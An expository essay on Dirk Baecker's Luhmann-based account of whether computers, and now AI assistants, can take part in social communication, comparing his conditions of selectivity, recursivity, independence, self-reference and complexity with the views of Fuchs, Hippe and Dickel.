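# Dirk Baecker on whether computers take part in social communication

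## Luhmann's concept of communication and his doubts about computers

Dirk Baecker (born 1955) is a German sociologist who works in the tradition of Niklas Luhmann's systems theory. He asks who or what can take part in communication, including whether computers can, because he finds nothing in the concept that limits it to human beings.

Whether computers take part in social communication depends more on what "communication" means than on how clever machines are. Luhmann (1927–1998) gave the word an unusual definition and built a theory of society on it.

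### One exchange, step by step

For Luhmann, a communication is a short event that unites three selections, each of which counts as a selection because something else was possible. Suppose Anna says, "It's cold in here," to Ben, who shares her office, and he answers. Luhmann rejects the everyday view that a message has travelled from Anna's head to Ben's.

The information is what Anna says, that the room is cold rather than stuffy or noisy. The utterance is her act of saying it to Ben at that moment, when she could have put on a jumper and kept quiet. Understanding occurs when whatever comes next distinguishes the information from the utterance. If Ben replies "The thermometer says twenty-one", he responds to the information. If he replies "Do you want me to shut the window?", he responds to the utterance by asking, in effect, why she spoke. Either way, he treats her remark as something somebody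 said, which completes the communication. Drawing on Luhmann's texts, Hippe (2024) explains in *Transklassische maschinelle Systeme* that a misunderstanding also completes it, provided the exchange can continue from there.

Understanding in this sense is not a state of Ben's mind; he may be thinking about lunch while he answers. The sociologists Harth and Lorenz (2017) stress in *„Hello World“* that communication continues through the follow-up that refers to the difference between information and utterance, whatever the people involved privately grasp.

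Luhmann holds that only communication produces further communication, which he calls operational closure. Anna's remark, for example, is over as soon as she has made it, so the conversation continues only if another remark follows. Ben's silent thought that she always complains is not part of the conversation unless he says it. *Who Qualifies for Communication?* (Baecker, 2011) argues that human beings, gods, animals and devils all cannot produce communication directly. They can only prompt it from outside, and the communication itself must then provide a reason to continue.

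Still, there would be no reply if Ben did not hear and think. Luhmann held that communication depends on consciousness in every operation. He called such a relation structural coupling, meaning that one system regularly stimulates another without becoming part of it. The conversation prompts Ben's thoughts and his thoughts disturb the conversation, but each reacts according to its own workings. The coupling happens mostly through language, since a spoken sentence both catches a listener's attention and contributes to the conversation.

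Luhmann also uses the term "double contingency" for the situation before anyone has spoken. What Anna says depends on what she expects of Ben, his reaction depends on what he thinks she wants, and both could act otherwise ("contingent", for Luhmann, means neither necessary nor impossible). If each waited for the other to commit, nothing would happen. Any remark breaks the deadlock, even one about the temperature, because it gives the other person something to accept or refuse. Harth and Lorenz, following the sociologist Gesa Lindemann, note that nobody can observe double contingency in a pure state. Theorists posit it as a problem in order to see social life as its solution, which makes it hard to test a machine for.

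### People outside society

For Luhmann, society is the whole of these events. It consists of communications, not people. Anna and Ben, with their bodies and minds, belong to society's environment.

Placing minds in society's environment does not demote them, since a conversation stops when there are none to address. But it changes the question about computers. If society consisted of people, one would judge whether a computer belonged by how closely it resembled them. In Luhmann's theory, minds and machines are both outside society, so the question becomes what something outside must be able to do for communication to couple with it as it couples with minds. Human beings may turn out to be the only candidates, but that now has to be argued. Baecker takes closure to mean that the search for possible communication can proceed "free from humanist bias".

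Harth and Lorenz think that the computer reveals a hidden human-centredness in systems theory. In their view, systems theorists say that only communication communicates, but still measure machines against the human mind.

### What Luhmann wrote in 1997

Luhmann published little on computers. He wrote a study of automation in public administration in 1966 and a few passages in *Die Gesellschaft der Gesellschaft* ("The Society of Society", 1997), his last major work to appear in his lifetime. In conversation with Hippe, Baecker said that Luhmann was more interested in computers than his publications suggest. The 1997 passages suggest two conflicting views.

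On page 117 Luhmann calls the computer the only alternative now in sight to the structural coupling of consciousness and communication, and says the consequences would be incalculable. (The sociologist Elena Esposito counts the remark among the most speculative in his work.) Although people build and program computers, he adds, the machines' workings are opaque to both minds and communication, yet affect both. He wants to ask what follows if computers establish a coupling of their own, between a reality that they construct and the minds or communications around them. He sets aside the familiar questions of whether computers resemble minds and could replace them, and whether a computer's internal operations count as communications. Because he could not foresee the consequences of such a coupling, he wanted every theory of society to keep an *Unbestimmtheitsstelle* for them, a place deliberately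 left undetermined.

This is a large concession, given the claim that communication needs consciousness in every operation. If there can be an alternative to consciousness, communication does not have to depend on minds, even though it always has so far.

Baecker reads the passage even more boldly, crediting Luhmann with the hypothesis that computers will learn to participate in communication. Luhmann mentions only coupling there, and a thermostat could perhaps satisfy some notion of coupling without anyone calling it a participant. But Baecker's reading has some support, because human participation in this theory is nothing more than coupling. A computer that related to communication exactly as a mind does would take part in the only sense in which Anna and Ben do.

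On pages 303 and 304, Luhmann asks whether, and how far, computers could replace or surpass communication in constituting society. According to Baecker, he thought it unlikely, because they would have to deal with ignorance as well as knowledge. In the office example, Anna speaks because Ben does not know that she is cold, and Ben may prefer her not to know that he opened the window. Communication depends on such gaps in knowledge, which people close or sometimes keep open on purpose, and a store of data has no obvious way of taking into account what the other side does not know. Baecker later turns this difficulty into a task for engineers. The only source here for Luhmann's reason is Baecker's short paraphrase, so its exact wording should not be given much weight. Luhmann quickly moves on to how communication changes when the knowledge in it comes through computers, and he observes worldwide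 networks that collect data, evaluate them and make them available again.

On page 309, Luhmann raises a different difficulty, which concerns the concept of communication more than the abilities of machines. Whoever enters data, he writes, does not know what will come out, and would not need the computer if they did. The reader cannot know whether anyone meant to tell them something, or what. Suppose Anna types the temperature into a building log every morning, and a month later a program shows Ben a ranking of the draughtiest offices. Ben has learned something that Anna did not say, and she may not know that the ranking exists. He has information but no clear utterance to distinguish it from. Hippe reports that Luhmann wondered whether his concept of communication still fitted such cases, left the question open, and suspected that a new medium was emerging.

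Luhmann doubted that computers could do what communication does, but he did not rule it out. "Exclusion" is too strong a word for his position, because his theory explicitly makes room for the possibility that they could.

Luhmann also described working with a much simpler device, his card index of paper slips, as a form of communication in his essay *Kommunikation mit Zettelkästen* ("Communication with Card Indexes"). Harth and Lorenz suppose that he wrote it because he saw that minds and social systems are not the only things that can produce surprising information. Their guess is plausible, and the essay is hard to reconcile with the view that Luhmann wanted to reserve communication for humans. A slip that turns up unexpectedly does supply information, but communication also requires utterance, and it is a stretch to say that the box has uttered anything.

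### Fuchs's test

The real case against computers taking part in communication comes from Peter Fuchs, another sociologist of Luhmann's school, in his 1991 essay *Kommunikation mit Computern?* ("Communication with Computers?"), which Harth and Lorenz quote at length. Fuchs begins by arguing that we should ask whether computers can be involved in communication in the way that is typical of minds, rather than whether they communicate with people.

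His condition follows from Luhmann's definition. A mind can take part in communication only if it can distinguish the selection of an utterance from the selection of information. Ben has to grasp that the room is cold and, separately, that Anna chose to mention it. To do so, he must see her as a system that refers to itself, somebody who could have kept quiet. Language helps him because it almost forces a listener to make this distinction, since a sentence is hardly ever produced by accident, whereas a raised hand may be. Whether computers can take part therefore depends on whether they look for such self-referring systems in their surroundings. Fuchs firmly denies that the computers of his day do this and sees little need to prove it.

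By "consciousness" he means the ability to pick something out as something in particular against a background of other possibilities, not felt experience, as Harth and Lorenz point out. He still thinks social communication takes place at a keyboard, but under special conditions, with consciousness on one side only.

The test is as good as it was in 1991, since it rests on the definition of communication, but Fuchs's "no" was about the machines of the time. A present-day chatbot that reads "It's cold in here" may well ask whether it should turn up the heating. In Ben's case, that kind of reply shows that he has noticed an utterance. Since machines can now reply in the same way, the reply no longer separates them from minds, and anyone who wants to keep Fuchs's "no" must say what the machine still lacks.

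Harth and Lorenz object to Fuchs's test because he looks for understanding inside the participant, whereas Luhmann placed it in the follow-up. A shopper who clicks "buy" on an Amazon book recommendation treats it as information that somebody or something conveyed, whatever went on inside the machine. This shows that communication can occur with an algorithm at one end, but Fuchs had already granted that. The argument is weaker against his narrower claim, because taking part as minds do means being able to take both roles. The click shows that the shopper's side can distinguish the information from the act of conveying it, but not that the machine could do so if the roles were reversed.

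### A rudimentary use of meaning

In her book, a philosophy dissertation from the Technical University of Darmstadt, Hippe tries to fill the place that Luhmann left undetermined, but without deciding in the machines' favour. She argues that it should be reserved for systems based on machine learning, not for computers in general. She calls these systems "transclassical machine systems", after the philosopher Gotthard Günther, who distinguished classical machines, which perform physical work, from transclassical ones, which produce information. Luhmann had borrowed Günther's term in 1997 without explaining it.

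Hippe's main claim concerns meaning, which for Luhmann is a way of selecting one possibility while keeping the others available to return to. He wrote in 1971 that a machine destroys the alternatives instead, so he described machines as working free of meaning. Hippe accepts this for conventional programs, where the programmers choose among real alternatives only while they write the code. A learning system is different, because it adapts to its surroundings and keeps some room for choice while it runs. That room is small, since people have set the goal and the learning procedure in advance. Hippe therefore speaks of "proto-contingent" selections in a medium of "proto-meaning", a term she takes from an earlier author, Lorentzen. Luhmann had supposed that such systems were entirely without meaning, but on her account they have a rudimentary form of it.

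Even so, Hippe expressly denies that they communicate. Their characteristic operation is computation, and they are coupled with society fundamentally through formal writing, that is, program code. She also denies that they understand in Luhmann's sense, which would require them to follow how another system refers to itself. Here she relies on Günther's principle that a machine can never have self-consciousness. If it cannot reflect on itself, it can hardly trace another system's self-reference. Much of her argument depends on this principle, which dates from the middle of the twentieth century and is not a finding about any particular system.

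Her emphasis on code also reflects when she wrote. She defended the thesis in July 2021, when people already talked to voice assistants such as Apple's Siri, but chatbots that can keep up a long conversation on almost any subject were not yet in mass use. The sociologist Florian Muhle, whom she discusses, starts from the same theory but reaches the opposite conclusion by looking at speaking robots. He argues that communication with a robot is possible if the robot can be treated in conversation as an address for remarks. Hippe regards her own question, about the type of system and its coupling, as more basic, and it does let her describe what learning machines contribute without first settling whether they are partners.

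## Baecker's conditions for taking part in communication

Baecker sets more conditions than Fuchs, who asked only whether computers can tell an utterance from information. In "Who Qualifies for Communication?", published in April 2011 in TATuP, a German journal of technology assessment, Baecker begins with three features he says communication has, which are selectivity, recursivity and closure. From these he concludes that a participant needs three properties, which are independence, self-reference and complexity. He admits that the features are hard to separate and that the three properties may turn out to be one, so the six cannot serve as a checklist for scoring a machine item by item.

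### What makes something communication

The idea of selectivity comes from Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in 1948. Shannon measured the information in a message by the set of possible messages it was selected from, regardless of what the message means. Suppose the heating system in Anna and Ben's office can send eight fault codes, all equally likely. Each code then carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to single out one of eight. In general, a message with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a code that turns up half the time carries one bit.

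Anna's remark that it is cold is not chosen from any such list. Baecker keeps Shannon's idea that information is a relation between the chosen message and the possible ones, but he drops the assumption that an engineer has fixed the possible ones beforehand. People construct the set of possible messages along with the message itself. Ben learns something about the heating if he hears the remark as one of several possible complaints about the building, but something about Anna if he hears it as one of several ways to restart yesterday's quarrel. In a later article (2017, *Teorías sistémicas de la comunicación*), Baecker treats the engineer's fixed alphabet as a special case of such socially made sets. With this change, information can no longer be measured in bits, because nobody can count a set that the participants are still making.

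Selectivity alone is a very easy condition to meet. Anything that "can do statistics" and revise its expectations in light of experience qualifies, including a spam filter. Baecker immediately adds that the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

Recursivity has three parts. A message is a message only if others come before and after it, since otherwise there would be no set of possible messages to compare it with. Several participants have to be involved, and each must realise that the communication depends on the others too. Lastly, what participants say must also affect them, an idea Baecker takes from the philosopher George Herbert Mead. Speakers are the first to hear what they say, as when Anna hears herself complaining and adds, "Sorry, I know you like fresh air."

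None of this is easy to observe, because a remark doesn't cause a particular reply the way a switch turns on a lamp. Baecker follows the psychiatrist Jurgen Ruesch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, who proposed in 1951 to look for the correction of errors. Ben says, "The window's shut." Anna answers, "No, the one behind you," and he turns round and closes it. He has corrected his mistake because she pointed it out to him. Baecker counts such a correction as evidence that the two are aware of each other.

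The 2017 article explains why the clue fits Baecker's concept. In one of Shannon's diagrams, an observer compares the message sent into a noisy channel with the one that comes out, and operates a correcting device. No participant in a conversation can do this, because each knows only its own selections. Baecker therefore assigns the observer's role to everyone involved, including any researcher who is watching.

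### How closure opens the search

Baecker uses Luhmann's concept of operational closure to keep open the possibility that machines take part in communication. Operational closure places human beings, as well as machines, outside communication, so being human cannot be what qualifies them to take part. One can then look for the quality that does qualify them and check what else has it. Baecker contrasts this approach with those of Aristotle, who assumed that people have a natural desire to talk, and Adam Smith, who assumed a natural wish to exchange. Starting from human nature in this way decides the question about computers before any computer has been examined.

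This step means that participants need not be human, but it does not obviously mean that they can lack minds. Baecker writes that a social system falters if there is no consciousness available for it to address. He deliberately leaves the question of what consciousness is to other disciplines, though he suggests, with William James, that consciousness may be a function rather than a thing. If so, something other than a human brain might perform it. Much depends on this question, because someone who thinks that only a conscious mind can take part could accept closure in full and still exclude computers.

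### What a participant needs

Independence means that a participant can turn away and leave at any moment. Social systems constantly press people to give up some of this freedom, since nobody could plan a meeting otherwise, but they must presuppose that people still have it. The terms on which people give it up vary widely and need not be voluntary, but some minimum of freedom must remain, and mere violence ends communication. Baecker makes the same point more simply in 2017 when he says that communication arises where somebody could also refuse or ignore it.

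For Baecker, participants must be able to refer both to the communication and to themselves. Otherwise nobody could attribute to them a decision to join in or to stay out. A door that swings shut has not turned away from anyone, because it cannot refer to itself. In Baecker's view, human beings need a body as well as consciousness for this, because it is through the body that they know where they begin and end.

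Complexity means that the participants cannot know what goes on inside one another. Baecker follows the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby in holding that one cannot understand something complex, only control it. Control here means building up a memory of past exchanges and using it to guide one's own part in the next, not giving orders. Ben cannot know what goes on inside Anna, but he remembers that joking about the cold went badly last time, so today he asks about the window instead.

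Baecker acknowledges that this portrait is a "highly liberal image" of opaque individuals who take part at will, which modern society developed after people had stopped belonging to fixed social ranks. This origin is awkward for an argument against humanist bias. Although the three properties are abstract enough for a machine to have them, Baecker found them by asking what qualifies modern human beings to take part in communication. Harth and Lorenz's complaint that systems theorists still measure machines against people has some force here.

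### The closing formula

Baecker condenses these conditions into a formula, which he states in words and as an equation in the notation of the mathematician George Spencer-Brown. An entity can take part in communication if it can "read constraints into degrees of freedom" without having to decide whether the freedom or the constraint belongs to itself, to the other side or to the situation. The idea goes back to his 2005 book *Form und Formen der Kommunikation*, which treats communication as a social process in which the parties attribute and use degrees of freedom.

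A degree of freedom is anything that could turn out one way or another, and a constraint narrows it. Each implies the other, since only something that could have been different can be constrained. Anna's remark about the cold constrains Ben, because even his silence will now count as an answer, but it also gives him options, such as shutting the window, offering her his jumper or disputing the temperature. Neither has to decide whether the problem lies with Anna, who feels the cold, with Ben, who likes fresh air, or with the boiler. They can leave that open as they continue talking. A thermostat can't leave anything open in this way, because its constraint is fixed and it always switches on at nineteen degrees.

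The formula adds to the six conditions a tolerance for leaving matters undecided. It is harder to apply than the conditions because Baecker names no observation that would show whether an entity feels obliged to make such attributions.

### The verdict of 2011

When he wrote the paper, Baecker thought the time of computers taking part in communication "probably has not yet come". The main obstacle was Luhmann's requirement that a participant deal with ignorance as well as knowledge. Baecker saw some promise in research on embedded systems, the computers inside machines such as cars, because engineers had to make very different components work together robustly. He also mentioned John von Neumann's idea of building reliable organisms from unreliable parts.

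Baecker thought engineers would first have to achieve mutual error correction with relative ease. The next step could be to enable machines to deal with ignorance. For this he drew on the computer scientist Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who in 1986 had treated "breakdown survival", the ability to carry on when the usual course of things fails, as the most telling proof of intelligence. These reasons concern the state of engineering. Nothing in the concept of communication ruled out machines taking part, so his verdict could change as engineering advanced.

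Baecker's 2011 paper concerns a "possible transformation". He writes that society would still have to develop structures that let artificial participants become opaque in their own way, and a culture with accepted reasons for believing or rejecting what computers tell us. He expected that some people would prefer to smash the machines, and thought that society should keep that option. Marchesi (2025), in *Os sistemas computacionais baseados nas premissas da teoria dos sistemas sociais*, a survey of Luhmannian writing on computers, overstates the paper's claim by attributing to it the view that we already live in a new form of society with computer systems at its centre.

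The paper appeared in a journal issue on "parasocial" relationships with software agents and robots. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the term in 1956 for the one-sided intimacy that audiences feel with performers on radio and television. Baecker rejects it for computers. As he reads it, the label assumes that only one side has selectivity, recursivity and independence, and that the other is a spectacle or a machine with no freedom of behaviour. He wants to begin with the communicative event, which can develop a momentum of its own even when no "real" person is present. He is right that the label prejudges the matter by assuming that the machine has no freedom. But if a particular machine failed his conditions, "parasocial" would fairly describe what its users were doing.

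### A 2026 assistant under the six conditions

Baecker does not test any particular machine, so the following example is this report's own. Suppose Anna uses an AI assistant that keeps notes from earlier conversations. She asks it to book a room for Thursday. It replies that she found the corner room too cold last time and offers her one on the south side.

Selectivity is the easiest condition for a language model to meet. The model calculates probabilities for what could come next, and every sentence from Anna changes them. The possibilities it selects from are also socially made, in Baecker's sense, because they derive from an enormous amount of human writing and from what Anna has said so far.

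The exchange also shows most of recursivity. The assistant's reply refers back to an earlier message and invites another. If Anna writes, "No, that was Ben, I was too warm," it changes its suggestion. If she asks for Thursday the 14th and the 14th is a Friday, it points that out and she corrects herself. Both sides thus correct errors, which engineers were still working to make possible in 2011. The assistant can also deal with its own ignorance in a modest way, by asking how many people are coming. Even Mead's first listener has a counterpart, since the model takes in each word it has produced before it produces the next. Baecker takes error correction as evidence of mutual awareness, which a sceptic will deny even while accepting that errors are corrected.

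Baecker says that we can neither see nor prove closure, so we cannot observe it in this exchange either. We can only decide to describe the exchange in terms of closure, so that the assistant's computations stay outside the communication, just as Anna's thoughts do.

The facts have changed most on the condition of independence. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the AI company gave two models of its assistant Claude the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat interfaces. The models may do so only as a last resort, when a user persists with abuse or harmful requests after several attempts at redirection, or when the user asks them to. They must not do so if someone might be at imminent risk of harm. The user can immediately open a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there.

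Claude's ability to end conversations now also backs up a rule for users. Anthropic's usage policy bans "sustained and needless" abuse of its models from 12 November 2026. Claude may end extreme conversations on Claude.ai and in the programming tool Claude Code, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12*. Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, describes this as the primary means of enforcement and notes that the policy does not explicitly mention banning users. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) points out that there are no published figures, so nobody outside the company can tell how often Claude ends conversations.

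It is still disputed whether Claude's ability to end a chat gives it the independence Baecker requires. He asks only for a minimum, and a call-centre worker who may hang up on abusive callers under company rules surely has that much. But the worker can also resign, or stop listening out of boredom, whereas Claude may leave only for reasons its maker has set. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) argue in *Claude’s Right to Die?* that ending a chat could be akin to unintended suicide, which would make it a poor example of walking away. The comparison may be weaker if notes outlast the chat, as they do for Anna's assistant, though it is unclear whether whatever reads them next week is the same entity that left.

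The same uncertainty affects self-reference. The assistant says "I" and can distinguish what it suggested from what Anna wanted, so it behaves as the condition describes. But it has no body to mark where it begins and ends, and its "I" could mean the model, which is holding many other conversations at once, or this one chat, or the chat together with the notes on Anna. Hippe, following Günther, would say that it refers to none of these. Baecker's condition is less strict than hers, but it requires a self that someone could identify.

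The condition of complexity is met, partly because the assistant keeps notes on Anna. She cannot trace how it arrives at an answer, so she relies on phrasings that worked before, and it adjusts its suggestions to its notes. Each controls its own part without understanding the other, much as Ben does with Anna.

### Dickel's objection

The assistant may do so well only because Baecker's concept suits machines from the start. The sociologist Sascha Dickel raises this objection to systems theory as a whole. In *Der kybernetische Blick und seine Grenzen* ("The Cybernetic View and Its Limits"), Dickel (2022) argues that the theory describes social life in purely formal and functional terms, as the processing of information, and thereby "symmetrises" humans and computers. He argues that a concept of communication that leaves open what the participants are can easily include machines, and cites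 the 2011 paper as an example. In a companion essay, *Die Imagination der Kommunikation*, Dickel (2022) goes further, arguing that anyone who accepts communication as the core of the social can hardly deny machines a part in it, because including them only requires exchanging one black box for another.

Dickel does not conclude that machines cannot communicate. He thinks the theory misses how society came to regard the difference as unimportant. Chatbots work only among people already used to chatting, who let a few lines of text stand for a person, whether they are writing or reading them. The screen makes it irrelevant whether there is a body behind it. When someone in the kitchen asks Amazon's voice assistant Alexa a question, the exchange depends on distant data centres that the user never notices. Dickel therefore wants sociologists to study interfaces, where gestures, voices and bodies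 turn into digital signals and much of them gets lost. He grants that Luhmann's theory could easily describe even the world of Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, in which automated financial instruments eventually exclude human beings from society. He counts this as both a strength and a weakness of the theory.

This objection to Baecker's list goes too far in one respect. If the concept made humans and computers alike by definition, Baecker could not have concluded in 2011 that computers probably did not qualify yet. His conditions allow the two to be compared, and computers can fall short in that comparison. But Dickel has a strong case against the selectivity condition, because Baecker took it from an engineer's theory of signals, which machines can be expected to satisfy.

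The 2011 paper contains a reply to this kind of criticism. Baecker writes that closure, system and communication itself are premises, which should be judged by whether they help in searching for evidence and turning it into a description. On this view, the concept should be judged by whether researchers find out more by treating machines as candidates than by ruling them out, and admitting them is not in itself a flaw. In 2017 Baecker acknowledges the danger that a school that judges its concepts by their usefulness can end up celebrating its own procedures while nobody else sees the benefit. He therefore wants a more tangible clue, and again offers error correction.

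Error correction is weaker evidence of communication than Baecker needs. When one computer sends another a file over the internet, the receiver signals which packets are missing and the sender transmits them again. Each responds to the other's behaviour and an error is corrected, yet hardly anyone would say that they had communicated in Luhmann's sense. Excluding them requires the conditions of independence and self-reference, which were both in dispute for Anna's assistant. Error correction also cannot reveal anything that has not passed through the interface. If Anna is shivering while she types, that is missing from both the assistant's input and the transcript a researcher reads, so Baecker's appeal to useful evidence does not answer Dickel's question about what gets lost on the way into the computer.

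## What Baecker thinks is new about computers as partners

Baecker sees nothing new in addressing something that isn't human. Earlier societies spoke to spirits, gods and animals and took a storm or a good harvest as a reply, and only modern society reserved communication for people. In *Communication with Computers* (2007), he therefore adds the coupling with computers to earlier structural couplings, those of traditional societies with spirits, ghosts and gods and that of modern society with human consciousness.

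For Baecker, computers are a new kind of partner because they calculate. A farmer's prayers don't affect whether a storm comes, but a computer's output depends on what people have entered. Nobody can tell from that output how the computer processed the data. Baecker has held this view since 2004, but he has been less consistent about whether calculating makes the computer a participant in communication.

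### Four media and their surpluses

Baecker places the computer in a history of media that he develops from Luhmann's 1997 book. Each new medium makes far more communication possible than people can respond to, which he calls a surplus of meaning. Society then has to change its structure (the way it divides itself up) and its cultural form (the way it selects from the new possibilities). He calls the society now forming around electronic media and computers the "next society", a name he takes from the management writer Peter Drucker. In the version of 2011, the scheme looks like this:

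| Medium | Surplus of meaning | Social structure | Cultural form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | Reference | Tribes | Boundaries |
| Writing | Symbols | Social strata | Purpose |
| Printing | Criticism | Functional systems, such as law, science and the economy | Equilibrium |
| Computers | Control | Networks | System |

Printing let readers lay several books side by side and find fault with any of them, so modern society had to learn to live with constant criticism.

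"Control" in the last row is best read in the sense Baecker took from Ashby, which covers Ben remembering that a joke went badly as well as a state watching its citizens. Computers record so much, and compare it so easily, that they create more opportunities to check on people and steer them than anyone can use. In *Digitalisierung* (2026), Baecker cites an estimate that a person's previous behaviour and current contacts predict about 40 per cent of the variance in what that person does. People receive the predictions as ratings and prompts, and adjust to them. In his chapter for Krenn, Hunt and Parycek's *(Un)ergründlich?* (2020), a volume on AI and social order, Baecker calls this loop, in which findings about how often people do something change how often they do it, "digitalisation".

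Baecker sometimes names the computer as the fourth medium and sometimes electronic media as a whole. The difference matters because only what computers add to earlier electronic media bears on whether they are partners. As he points out, the telegraph, the telephone, radio and television already worked at nearly the speed of light, but a telephone only passes on what the caller said. Computers put text, pictures and behaviour into one format and can calculate with all of it together, so a company can combine religious, political and economic data without regard for the distinctions modern society is used to making.

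Baecker has given the cultural form in the last row several names. He suggested "temporal form" in 2007 and "system" in 2011. In 2020 he wrote of a "culture of complexity" and, in *Form und Medium der Digitalisierung*, his paper for that year's congress of German sociologists, of the "fleeting form of structural coupling". The last phrase refers to structures that have an effect only while something calls them up. A list of search results is a fair example, since a program assembles it for one person at one moment. The 2007 name and the congress name both concern time, but it isn't obvious that all four mean the same thing. Baecker could fill in the first three rows with hindsight, but the fourth is a forecast. He still seems to be looking for the right word for it, though his diagnosis of the surplus has hardly changed.

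In the congress paper, Baecker also explains what the new form is for. He argues that society can answer control only with more complexity, so people and situations become harder to calculate as computers calculate more. Modern society did something similar when it met the demands of politics and the economy with individuals whom nobody could see through. Yet in the 2026 book, Baecker follows Hans-Georg Moeller and Paul D'Ambrosio, who argue that people now cultivate a profile that others can find and compare, and supply the data for it themselves. In 2011, he had based his conditions for participants on the older, opaque individual. If Moeller and D'Ambrosio are right, the people he compares computers with are changing too.

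### From calculating along to communicating along

Luhmann had noted that whoever enters data does not know what will come out. In 2004, in a passage that Harth and Lorenz quote, Baecker observed that a reader also cannot tell from the output on a screen or printout how the computer processed the data or who entered them. The author of an anonymous letter is also unknown, but somebody chose its words, whereas nobody chose the order of the offices in Ben's ranking of draughty rooms. Baecker called the computer a *Mitrechner*, something that calculates along with people, and wrote that no phenomenon was a harder test of Luhmann's theory.

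Three years later he wrote that the computer would *mitkommunizieren*, or communicate along, because it processes information by calculating, while a printing press only reproduces and distributes it. The prefix *mit-* is vague, so the word could mean that the computer makes contributions of its own or only that it alters other people's. According to Harth and Lorenz, Baecker did not examine that question closely until 2011.

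In his other 2007 text, on communication with computers, Baecker describes more exactly what is lost. By separating data input from retrieval, the computer also separates utterance from understanding, so users cannot trace what reaches them back to anything a person did or meant. They see only a screen, while what Baecker calls an "invisible machine" works behind it. He writes that people had known this relation between a surface and a hidden depth only from religion and art.

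The comparison with religion helps explain why people manage so easily with a partner they can't inspect, since they have had practice with, for instance, statues of gods. But a sceptic could use the same comparison to argue that treating a computer as a partner does not show that it is one, because people communicated with gods for thousands of years without any god having to do anything. To answer the sceptic, Baecker would need to say what the computer contributes, and calculation is the obvious candidate.

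In 2016 Baecker wrote that the concept of a social system can now also include communication with computers, and possibly with other sufficiently complex units. He added that systems theorists had developed the concept for communication in which only human beings, with independent bodies and consciousness, took part. Harth and Lorenz read too much into this when they conclude that he had come to regard computers as participants as a matter of course. The concept can include communication with computers even if no computer yet takes part in it, and Baecker had already allowed for such communication in 2011, when his verdict on actual computers was "probably not yet".

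His writing from 2020 supports the more cautious reading. In the congress paper, he follows a suggestion of Luhmann's in treating digitalisation as a kind of structural coupling. A system digitalises its surroundings when it turns continuous, resistant circumstances into yes-or-no distinctions that it can work with. Minds and conversations have done this since long before computers existed. Anna's body registers a gradual drop in temperature, while the conversation with Ben handles the remark that it is cold, which he can accept or reject.

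Apps, posts and "likes" are further mechanisms of coupling. Each has what the computer scientist Frieder Nake calls a subface, where the program runs, and a surface, where people see and interpret the result. The program waits in a loop until something happens on the surface, then computes data that nobody can attribute directly to any participant. Baecker made the same observation in 2004, but this time he uses it to describe a link between systems and does not conclude that the program is a new party to the conversation.

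Baecker also argues that AI still lacks operational closure. A mind works on what it hears in its own way, but AI programs, in his view, are still directly controlled by their environment. Engineers may put any number of steps between an "if" and a "then" and add statistics, but both still follow the environment's rhythm. This is a stricter demand than he made in 2011, when he treated minds and machines as equally outside communication because communication itself is closed. Now a machine would need its own closure before it could produce and maintain itself as living beings, minds and societies do.

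### An alien intelligence

The title of Baecker's 2026 book has a line through it. According to the publisher's summary, Suhrkamp's *Digitalisation* (2026), the line stands for society, which disrupts digitalisation. In the preface, Baecker explains that digitalisation takes place both with society's help and against it, and that nobody can compute society.

In the preface and opening chapter, which lead up to a chapter called "Kommunikation mit Rechnern" ("Communication with Computers"), Baecker distinguishes between the intelligence of people, of machines and of communication. People live, machines calculate and communication informs, he writes, "possibly some more than others". The idea that communication has its own intelligence is unusual. It follows from Luhmann's view that a conversation is a system in its own right, whose course neither Anna nor Ben determines. If Luhmann is right,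 a machine can make a difference to the conversation without thinking like Anna, just as Ben can.

Baecker had prepared this step in his 2020 chapter, where he distinguished artificial, neuronal, mental and social intelligence and insisted that none reduces to another. In the book he argues that the long effort to measure computers against human intelligence was misleading. A machine can copy an ability that seems unique to people, such as intuition or hesitation, as soon as somebody describes it exactly enough. And once researchers compared human intelligence with machines, it turned out to be several kinds, including the imagination of consciousness, the brain's matching of impressions with memory, and the social skill of sizing up a situation, so it is unclear which of them a machine should match.

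Baecker calls the machines' own kind of intelligence "alien" rather than "artificial", because the way neural networks learn corresponds to no intelligence known before. Yet he also stresses a similarity between machines and people. Critics often say that machines merely make statistical predictions, and Baecker replies that people do so too. Brains constantly predict what they are about to perceive, and social life would be impossible if nobody could tell the expected from the surprising. Both claims can be true if machines and people both predict but learn to do so differently, though "alien" is mainly a description of what the machines' intelligence is not.

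Baecker expects a "new, ecological Enlightenment" in which people discover that animals, plants, rivers, forests and cities, like computers, observe and have intelligence of their own. Machines are one form among many, though their advantage may be that researchers could use them to model the others. The non-human partners that modern society had excluded from communication thus return as objects of a science of cognition.

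In *Der Durkheim-Test*, his keynote at the Data Week in Leipzig on 1 June 2026, Baecker also describes what has changed in the machines themselves. He speaks of opaque algorithms, learning data and unreliable machines, and credits the diagnosis to the sociologist Athanasios Karafillidis, who likens AI to a laboratory accident. Opacity was already a theme in 2004. The preface to the book helps explain the less obvious term "learning data". Baecker describes data there as chance events that are held still for a moment and then form a new pattern with other data. Anna's complaint about the corner room means one thing beside a temperature reading and another beside six complaints from her colleagues, although the entry itself has not changed.

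Unreliability is the most interesting of these for the question of partners. Luhmann had described technology as a simplification that works, so people normally expect a machine to do the same thing every time. A machine that might answer differently tomorrow is closer to double contingency. But unreliability makes a machine a candidate for partner only if its deviations respond to what the other side has said, and those of a faulty thermostat do not.

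### Star's test and Baecker's version of it

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by whether people mistake its answers for a human's. Baecker wants to replace this with the Durkheim test, which the American sociologist Susan Leigh Star proposed in her 1989 paper *The Structure of Ill-Structured Solutions*. The paper appeared in a volume on distributed AI, the study of how several programs or people can solve a problem together. Star named the test after Émile Durkheim (1858–1917), a founder of sociology. In her version, a community designs, accepts, uses and modifies a system in the course of its work. The system is intelligent to the extent that it is useful to that work, can adapt, and makes room for different points of view while improving communication between the people who hold them.

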